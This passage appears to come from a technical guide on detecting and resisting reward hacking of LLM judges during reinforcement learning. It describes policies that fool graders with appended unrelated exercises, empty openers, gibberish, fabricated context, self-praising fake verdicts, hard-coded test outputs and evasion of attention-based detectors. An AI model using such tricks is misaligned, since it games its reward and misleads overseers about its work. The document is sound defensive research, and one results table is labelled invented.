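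Appended exercises, like distractor sentences, contain no instruction for the judge. Hung and colleagues selected their heads using commands, so those heads may not react to an exercise such as a matrix multiplication. The focus score does fall whenever attention leaves the instruction, whatever draws it away. But a failed attempt and an appended exercise are both part of the response, so attention could move from one to the other without changing the score. A developer would need to select heads using appended exercises and compare attention on the two parts. AttnDA's improvement with matching training data suggests that this could work.

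Long responses may lower the score even when they contain no trick, since each head spreads its attention over more tokens. Hung and colleagues found that length had little effect, but Kawasaki and Lee found that on AgentDojo's much longer inputs, the scores of clean and attacked examples largely overlapped. Comparing responses of similar length would help, unless the policy has started to pad all of them.

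Finally, a policy could learn to write text that diverts the judge without disturbing the measured heads. *BASIS* (2026), which describes another attention-based detector, and *AttnTrace* both test attacks optimised to evade the detector as well as mislead the model. *AttnTrace* reports that its method remained effective. Neither test involved a policy that adapts over hundreds of updates. A policy can't adapt to a check that never affects its reward, so a developer who only records the result avoids this problem. Withholding rewards from flagged responses removes that protection.

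### Deleting the added text

A deletion test removes everything after the first complete answer and has the judge grade the response again. Take the earlier question about a train that leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, where the right answer is 155 minutes. Suppose a policy writes:

> From 14:10 to 16:10 is 120 minutes. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 25 minutes. The journey takes 145 minutes. Now find the area of a rectangle 12 cm by 15 cm. 12 × 15 = 180. The area is 180 square centimetres.

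The judge answers Yes to the full response but No when a program removes everything after "145 minutes", so the verdict seems to depend on the rectangle. A single pair of verdicts could differ by chance, so the developer has the judge grade each version 20 times and tries a few more changes. The results below are invented.

| Version of the response | Yes verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| As written | 18 |
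| Rectangle deleted | 1 |
| Rectangle replaced by true remarks about trains, equally long | 3 |
| Rectangle moved in front of the train calculation | 16 |
| Area changed to a wrong number, 170 | 4 |
| Train calculation deleted, rectangle kept | 17 |

The second row shows that the added text caused the Yes, and the third makes length an unlikely reason. The exercise works in either position, so the judge isn't just relying on whatever comes last. It gets a Yes even when the response doesn't attempt the train problem, but not when the exercise's own arithmetic is wrong. Together, these results would be good evidence that the judge was grading the wrong problem. Rahman and colleagues interpreted the *ScalePRM* failures this way but didn't test that interpretation. If the exercise with the wrong area had also received 18 Yes verdicts, the judge would more likely be approving unfamiliar responses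 whatever they contained.

A developer would run the test on a few hundred saved responses and would need to regrade the same responses unaltered as a baseline. The judge accepted some of the rewarded responses by luck, so grading them again will turn some verdicts to No even if nothing has changed. If 150 of 200 verdicts change after deletion and 12 change when the judge regrades the original text, the deletion accounts for about 138 of the changes.

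Cutting text can also give misleading results. The response to the walking problem contained the same exercise twice, so removing one copy might not have changed the verdict. If the program cuts too early, the judge may reject the response because it is incomplete. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing solution steps substantially changed the scores of mathematics reward models, most of all when only the final answer remained.

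The researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they deleted the question from the reward model's input, accuracy still reached 66.1%. A grader that hardly needs the question is less likely to notice that an exercise answers a different one. The reward models did react more when the researchers substituted another problem's question or changed the numbers in the original, so they could detect a mismatch to some degree. A developer can try the same deletion on any judge in a few minutes.

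If the verdict stays the same when the added text is deleted, that doesn't show the text was harmless either. The judge may have accepted the original attempt on its own, or its verdict may depend little on the response at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed responses so that the correct verdict on a criterion should also reverse. The judge's verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the reversed responses may have been faulty, but such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole result.

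The judge should grade every version with the prompt and output format used in training. In an example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered No when asked whether they were similar. A deletion test with a 1-to-5 scale might therefore be weak evidence about a judge that writes Yes or No in training.

### Moving it to other responses

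A transplant test takes the added text from a rewarded response and attaches it to other responses, much as the audit before training does with candidate patterns. If the rectangle exercise raises acceptance on 300 failed attempts at unrelated problems, it should be one of the first patterns to patch. If it helps only the original train response, something about the combination of that response and the exercise misled the judge.

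The test should add the text to failed attempts, empty responses and correct answers. The failed attempts should ideally come from before training, since later ones may already contain other tricks. Including correct answers shows whether the text can also make a verdict worse, as it might with a judge that treats any addition as suspicious.

*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports similar experiments with judges that rate how well a passage answers a search query. The researchers inserted unrelated sentences and varied their position and number, a sensible way to look for the most harmful arrangement. They also told GPT-4o to give low scores to passages with random or malicious additions. The insertions succeeded less often but still at a high rate, and the judge's ordinary ratings agreed less with people's. A developer who changes the judge's prompt after a transplant test should therefore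 regrade clean responses too.

### Rewording, and a policy that learned a layout

Some additions, such as headings, bold type and a confident tone, are hard to cut out because they run through the whole response. A developer can instead rewrite the response in another style, keep the content the same and compare the verdicts.

Su (2026) used this test in *When the Judge Gets Played* after an anomaly in one of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In the anomalous run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. After about 400 steps with nothing unusual, the policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other runs did this.

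Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference or its main words. By this measure, 85% of the accepted answers were wrong. Noise in the judge did not cause these errors, because GPT-4o's acceptance rate varied by only about one percentage point when it graded the same responses five times. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate on this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

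The policy had learned a layout with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether the layout affected the verdicts, Su had GPT-4o add structure to several models' responses without changing the answers, then judged them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the rewriter. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4o accepted.

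| Qwen3-4B trained on | Test questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | not reported |
| A mixture of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Nothing further | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| A mixture of tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
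| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The models without the trick gained 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers, and that the HotpotQA-only policy gained little because the layout of its answers already suited the judge. The table supports the second conclusion in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth that policy gained 10 points, about as much as the others.

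The gains could also have come from corrected answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model, and either could have corrected a wrong answer while tidying it, despite the instruction. GPT-5's rewrites generally produced larger gains, which is consistent with this explanation. Su could have tested it by checking how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer, but doesn't report doing so.

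Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a correction for imperfect rewrites. They rewrite the response twice, first to change the feature and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For a response *y* that has the structured layout, the estimated effect on the reward *R* is

$$\delta = R(y_{\text{plain} \to \text{structured}}) - R(y_{\text{plain}})$$

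The plain version is a rewrite of *y*, and the structured version is a rewrite of the plain one. If the rewriter always fixes spelling, both versions have correct spelling, and its effect on the score cancels out. A corrected fact also cancels out if it survives the second rewrite. The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score by the same amount whatever the layout.

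A developer may not need a language model to test the effect of layout, because a program can strip the symbols for headings, bullets and bold type and leave every word in place. Running this test on the HotpotQA-only policy's responses would have shown directly whether its 31.3% depended on layout. The "Key context" sections need a separate deletion test because they add claims as well as structure. Su describes these sections as fabricated, and they appeared in 55% of that policy's HotpotQA responses. GPT-4o may have treated the invented facts as support for the answer.

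Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with five lines. The judge now checks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su has done many more runs and has not seen the behaviour again. The simpler judge may well be the reason, but the original fault appeared in only one run of 16. If each later run had the same one-in-16 chance of the fault, it would take 47 clean runs to be 95% confident that something had changed, and Su doesn't say how many runs followed the change. The new judge also does the evaluation, so a trick that fools it would look like progress unless someone compared the responses with the references.

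### Choosing between the tests

| | Attention-based check | Changing the response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No extra run, but more memory | At least one more verdict per changed response |
| Access | The judge's attention weights | Only the judge's verdicts |
| What a positive result proves | The judge's attention resembles its attention in known attacks | The verdict depends on the changed text, if the change altered nothing else |
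| Main weakness | Untested on judges in training, and poor on unfamiliar inputs | Needs a guess about which text to change |

The extra memory can be substantial. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, though they expect a better implementation to reduce it. Testing only a sample of responses adds few verdicts. With 512 responses per step, regrading 25 accepted ones adds about 5% to the number of verdicts, while regrading all 512 doubles it. If a judge is available only through a company's interface, changing the response is usually the only option.

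Attention could still help to choose what to delete. A method like *AttnTrace* could flag a suspicious passage in a long essay, and grading the essay again without that passage could show whether it affected the verdict. Attention would only suggest a cause, not prove one. Nobody has published this combination for a judge in training.

Neither kind of test shows that an answer is wrong. A response may lose its Yes because the deleted text contained a necessary step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that training records containing only a verifier's own labels can't show which accepted responses are correct, however complete the records are. More verdicts from the same judge have a similar limit, so the developer also needs a reference answer, a held-out checker or a person to read the response.

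Building a successful test into the reward may be risky. For example, a policy rewarded only for a Yes that survives deletion could learn to move its added text to wherever the program doesn't cut. *CRoS* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards meant to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. These rewards are based on removing part of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Models trained this way wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often failed to derive the answer.

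## Training a judge that is harder to divert

Once a developer knows which text changes a judge's verdict, they can also train the judge until that text stops working. The simplest way is to add examples of the trick to the judge's training data and label them as failures. Another way is to train a second model to search for tricks, or to write arguments against each response for the judge to read.

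### Judges that accepted an opening phrase

The best-known attempt, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a failed training run. Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each response against a reference answer. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge passed about 90% of these empty responses.

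The researchers then tried ten such strings on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of how well graders compare real answers with references.

| Judge | Strings accepted, average | Strings accepted, worst case | Accuracy on real answers |
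|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 80.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 85.3% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 50.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 88.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86.8% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 84.4% |

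These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens because large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. The judge in *Debate as Reward* made a similar mistake when it filled in a placeholder.

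If that is right, hiding the question from the judge should help. Doing so cut the 72B model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning questions. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable, and raised the 7B model's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%. A developer who grades mathematics against an answer key should therefore try hiding the question before training a new judge.

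### Twenty thousand first sentences

The last two rows of the table show the judges that Zhao and colleagues trained. They added 20,000 negative examples (11% of the total) to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For each example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution and kept only the first sentence, which typically stated what the problem asked for. They labelled these fragments NO and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

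The added examples account for only part of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM, the same base model fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples alone, already accepted only 1.1% of the strings. The new examples reduced that to 0.1%. Nearly all of Multi-sub RM's remaining weakness was on the open-domain questions, where the new examples reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Accuracy on real answers hardly changed. Master-RM-7B scored about half a point lower than Multi-sub RM on the standard VerifyBench and two points higher on the hard version. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

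This result is still some way from solving the problem of appended content. The added examples teach a judge to reject responses that stop before reaching an answer, but an appended exercise includes a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues did not study misleading text at the end of a response, which they leave to future work. They also don't report training a policy against Master-RM, so the judge has passed only a test with fixed strings.

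### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested their verifier in training, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 20,000 of its own assessments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

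They then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. A rule checked each answer first, and the verifier rechecked those the rule rejected. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, barely better than the 55.0% reached with the rule alone. With the untuned verifier, training stayed stable and the policy reached 57.3%.

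The failure recurred on two other training sets, after about 400 and 200 steps, so it was not bad luck. To see what had changed, the researchers tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The table shows each verifier's acceptance rate for six of the 13 kinds.

| Text in place of an answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes such as a claim to know that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
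| Explanations of an answer | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| HTML or Markdown | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Prompt injection | 5.3% | 16.1% |

Five of the six rates rose, most of them modestly. Gibberish became less effective in the test, even though the policy later used it. The untuned verifier was also unsafe. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Another possible explanation is that the policy did not happen to write the kinds of text that fool this verifier, and so could not learn to use them.

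Differences between the prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for untuned verifiers contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The tuned verifier also received the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that including the question makes empty answers more likely to pass. A fair test would give the tuned and untuned verifiers the same prompt.

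Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Multi-sub RM was far more resistant than its base model. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy was still rising at the end. They recommend such verifiers because a trick has no written reasoning to steer. But Qwen2.5-72B also answered with only YES or NO, and it passed two thirds of the empty strings, so the training data must matter too. The advice also may not extend to open-ended tasks, where policies exploited all the judges that Liu and colleagues trained to give only a score.

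### How accuracy and resistance come apart

A judge's measured accuracy is an average over the responses in a test set. If *s* is the share of responses that contain a trick, *e* is the judge's error rate on ordinary responses and *a* is the rate at which it accepts the trick, then

$$\text{total error} = (1 - s)\,e + s\,a$$

Ordinary test sets contain almost no tricks, so *s* is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on *e*. Suppose fine-tuning cuts *e* from 10% to 6% but raises *a* from 20% to 35%. The tuned judge looks better in the test, but it makes more errors than the original once the trick appears in more than 21% of responses. Training a model against the judge increases *s* because the trick raises the model's reward.

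One likely reason that *a* rises is that fine-tuning controls a judge's verdicts only on text like its training data. Huang and colleagues' data consisted of serious attempts to answer 1,000 questions. No example constrains the verdict on a lone brace, so fine-tuning can shift it either way. Many of the correct answers that a rule misses are oddly written, and learning to accept them may also make a judge readier to accept text with no recognizable form.

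### Search, label, retrain, repeat

Adversarial training supplies the missing examples by searching for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such a loop, called Adv-RM, for reward models that return a number:

1. Train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.
2. Keep the responses where the disagreement is unusually large, and label each one worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt.
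3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train the reward model again from scratch.
4. Attack the new model, and stop when the attack no longer works.

The attacker's reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*R*₁ is the target's score, *R*₂ is the second model's score, and *T* is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses. *C* is a constant that keeps the second case below the first. With λ at 10, the attacker gets a reward of 16.2 for a response that scores 1.2 with the target and −1.5 with the second model. It gets −10.8 for a good response that scores 1.2 with both, so it gains nothing by writing well.

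The attack worked on leading reward models of the time, and each had a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models gave high scores to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and another to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

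The loop needs no human labels because it treats strong disagreement as a sign of poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement helps find tricks but is nearly useless for grading ordinary responses.

Retraining the judge made later training more stable. On real preference data, policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. In simulations where the true score was known, the best policy was only a little better than before, so the main benefit is that training can safely run longer. Two rounds of retraining tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies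 worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

This search misses weaknesses that both models share. If both would accept an appended exercise, they don't disagree, so the attacker gets no reward for finding it. In mathematics, a developer can avoid this by replacing the second model with an answer key, even if only some of the problems have one. The attacker would then search for responses that the judge accepts but whose answers don't match the key, and the labels would be correct by construction.

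### Adding an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a small classifier, the auditor, to watch it. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuine. In the first stage, an attacking policy called the hacker tries to score highly without alarming the auditor, while the auditor learns from the hacker's latest outputs. In the second stage the auditor is frozen, and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

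$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *γ* sets how harshly suspicion counts.

One experiment used programming tasks where a model could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Responses that cheated | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no protection | 56.9% | 37.1% |
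| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both methods used the hacker's outputs. Using them for a separate auditor worked much better than using them to retrain the reward model. Even with the auditor, cheating was almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

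Beigi and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. With GRPO instead, the gate would have the same weakness as a partial deduction for bad formatting, so a developer should set the reward to exactly 0 whenever *A* falls below a threshold.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

In both of these schemes, the grader stops learning before the main training run begins. A developer could instead keep updating the judge during the run, so that it learns from the tricks the policy is using, but this requires a source of correct labels. A judge that trains on its own verdicts will reinforce its own mistakes, and the confidence scorer in Intuitor shows that updating a grader doesn't by itself make it reliable. Bukharin and colleagues cite an adversarial scheme for training verifiers by Kirchner and colleagues, but it works only on tasks where a rule can check the answer. That restriction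 is acceptable for a developer who has answer keys for some problems and wants to train on others.

Beigi and colleagues found that, in the first stage of auditing, an auditor that improves too quickly leaves the hacker with nothing to learn from, while one that improves too slowly misses new tricks. They therefore updated the auditor only when the hacker was getting past it. They also kept old outputs that were hard for the auditor to judge, so that it wouldn't forget earlier tricks. A judge updated during a real run would need a similar store. Otherwise the policy could return to an old trick once the judge had stopped seeing examples of it.

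Updating the judge makes the run harder to monitor, because a reward of 0.7 at step 1,000 no longer means the same as it did at step 100.

### Examples aimed at appended content

Master-RM, Adv-RM and the auditor were not trained on failed attempts followed by a correct solution to an unrelated problem, which are the most direct examples of solution appending. The closest method is RRM, which adds training pairs in which the worse response was written for a different prompt, so the reward model has to check whether a response fits the question. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong baseline, though policies trained with Adv-RM were more stable. However, a response written for a different prompt is easier to spot than a failed attempt with an unrelated solution appended, because nothing in it addresses the question.

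A program can build the missing examples cheaply from saved responses and an answer key. For the train question, whose right answer is 155 minutes, a useful set might look like this:

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation ending in 145, then a correct exercise about a rectangle | No |
| The same exercise, then the wrong calculation | No |
| The exercise alone | No |
| Correct calculation ending in 155, then the exercise | Yes |
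| Wrong calculation ending in 145, then a correction to 155 | Yes |

Without the fourth row, a judge could learn to reject any response that contains two problems, even if it solves the assigned one. A separate format rule can deal with the rambling. The fifth row keeps the judge from learning that only the first answer counts. Varying the position keeps it from learning to ignore whatever comes last, as Jia and Liang's retrained reading model apparently did.

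A judge that marks individual steps could be trained with a third mark, such as "irrelevant", for steps like those in the rectangle exercise. Every one of those steps is correct, so labelling them "incorrect" would teach the judge bad arithmetic.

The training data should also include contrasting examples for invented rules. A refusal that cites a made-up policy should get a low score, and the same refusal should get a high score when the developer's instructions contain that policy. To score both correctly, the judge has to check where the rule came from. Master-RM used 20,000 added examples and Adv-RM did best with about 1,000, so it makes sense to start small and measure accuracy on clean responses after each addition.

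### A critic that argues against the response

Debate adds a second model, the critic, to convince the judge that a response is wrong. If a policy appends an exercise, the critic can flag it in one sentence, so the judge doesn't have to notice it unaided.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key and did not change during training. The policy wrote both the solutions and the critiques, under different prompts. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critique received 0.25.

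In runs without a critic, the policy learned to add commentary that effectively praised its own responses, written as if by the judge and the critic. This commentary appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In the printed example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters could remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. In fact, letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive at any point among the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, that gives *k* + 2 possibilities, so the right answer is

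$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its derivation, the policy wrote a string of made-up verdicts, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and "Easy win". The judge accepted 128.

The commentary may not have caused that verdict. The judge's explanation repeats the faulty derivation and doesn't mention the imaginary verdicts, and the researchers don't report regrading the response without them. But the commentary spread to nearly every response, so it probably raised the reward, or at least appeared alongside text that did. The habit was easy to discover because the policy's prompt described the judge, the critic and the reward.

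With a critic, the policy did not start writing this commentary, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a small gain of two points. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful than the gain itself because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop a run.

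The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solutions. Slower updates alone would delay any exploit, but they less obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When critiques had no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long ones, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that even then the critic used bold type and capital letters and announced "irrefutable" flaws. Telling it to be honest made no difference, because its reward came only from defeating the solution. The word limit could keep a critic from explaining a subtle error in a proof, but a critic needs fewer than 20 words to point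 out that the last paragraph solves a different problem.

When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic made unsupported claims and invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. Letting the policy answer the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with one critique.

The critic has to keep learning as well. In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Two simpler ideas also failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster exploitation, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and hastened the decline.

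### Whether resistance extends to new tricks

The main objection to training a sturdier judge is that each round covers only the tricks someone has already found. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that Adv-RM's attacker writes only natural-language responses, and presents an attack that searches outside readable text. Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, which shows that the reward model resists that attacker but gives little evidence that it resists others. The attacks also transferred poorly between reward models, so tricks that fool one judge may be a bad guide to what fools another.

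New variants are also easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar to their original strings. One of these, "Let's do this step by step", got past GPT-4o on half of the grade-school problems.

But there is some evidence that a judge can learn to resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Master-RM's negative examples were all full sentences, and the researchers checked that they included none of the ten test strings. Yet on open-domain questions, Master-RM accepted a blank space 0.1% of the time and a colon 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% and 11.0% for Multi-sub RM. The judge seems to have learned something like "this contains no answer", which covers more than the sentences it saw. Beigi and colleagues report that an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped to suppress others. They also found that a hacker trained only to cheat on code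 became 22.5% more sycophantic, or readier to agree with a user who is wrong. If exploits share features inside the reward model, a detector can learn them.

Training a judge on one kind of failing example probably protects it only against others that fail for the same reason. Empty strings and opening sentences share a reason, so training on one helps with the other. Examples of appended exercises probably won't protect against invented rules, or the reverse, because the two fail for different reasons.

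Debate avoids part of the objection because the critic can respond to a trick that nobody has listed. But the judge is still fixed, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something counteracts it. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

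A developer can measure whether the judge's training transfers to new tricks by leaving whole families of tricks out of the training data. For example, the judge could train on exercises placed after a failed attempt, then be tested on exercises placed before it, switches to an easier problem, and self-praise. If acceptance falls only for the family it trained on, the judge has learned to recognise a pattern instead of checking which question the response answers. The developer should then train a small policy against the judge for a short run, since the verifier of Huang and colleagues looked like an improvement until a policy had trained against it for 450 iterations.

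## Watching the run and responding when the fault appears

A judge that passes every test before training can still fail during the run, so a developer needs frequent measurements to catch the failure early. Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 evaluation problems twice each, and checked the 200 responses with pattern detectors and a hidden answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used 300 test prompts every 25 steps. In a run with 512 responses per step, checking 200 responses every 10 steps adds only about 4% to the number of responses graded.

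### What to record

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge reward | A sudden jump, or a maximum reached very early | Whether the policy improved or found a trick |
| Held-out checker's score on a sample | Reward rising while quality falls | Text that misleads the checker too |
| Response length | Collapse to an opening phrase, or padding | A trick that takes up as much space as an honest answer |
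| Share of responses with text after the first answer | Appended exercises, self-praise and false endings | Additions before or inside the answer, and most tricks in essays |
| Number of answers per response | A second problem | A switch to an easier problem with a single answer |
| Common openings and phrases, compared with the starting model | One template spreading across many prompts | A method that changes its wording each time |
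| A few top-scoring responses, read by a person | Tricks that nobody thought to count | Rare tricks, and habits that look harmless in one response |

Averages can hide the start of a problem. If 5% of responses triple in length, the average length rises by only 10%, so the longest and shortest responses are worth recording too.

The row on common phrases matters because repetition is hard to notice when reading responses one at a time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model that predicts psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay", which would not look worrying in any single reply, grew from almost none to about 60%. When they trained a model to write stories, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic",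 whatever the prompt.

The held-out checker's score is noisy on a small sample. With 200 responses and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a three-point drop may be chance. Lyu and colleagues' rule of a five-point rise that lasts for two evaluations is a reasonable starting point for an alarm.

### When the checker has the same weakness

The held-out checker is the most useful automatic signal, but the policies that Liu and colleagues trained misled their held-out checker, and only reading the responses exposed the trick. A second language model used as the checker is therefore a weaker safeguard than an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a person.

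If a developer can check only with language models, several from different companies are better than one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, and calculated the share that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Because the measure counts only new credits, it is sensitive to what the policy is currently learning, but it can't detect an error that all three models share.

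The same researchers also tried a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses to each question, and measured the probability the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three-model panel's score peaked. The training judge's reward always peaked at or just before the end of the run, so it gave developers no reason to stop early. However, the gap can only show when progress has stalled, not what the policy is doing instead, and measuring it requires a rubric.

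### How many responses to read

If a pattern appears in a share *r* of responses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen responses contain no instance is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r)}$$

For a pattern in 2% of responses, this gives 2.996 / 0.0202 = 148.3, or 149 responses. Reading ten gives only an 18% chance.

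| Share of responses with the pattern | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
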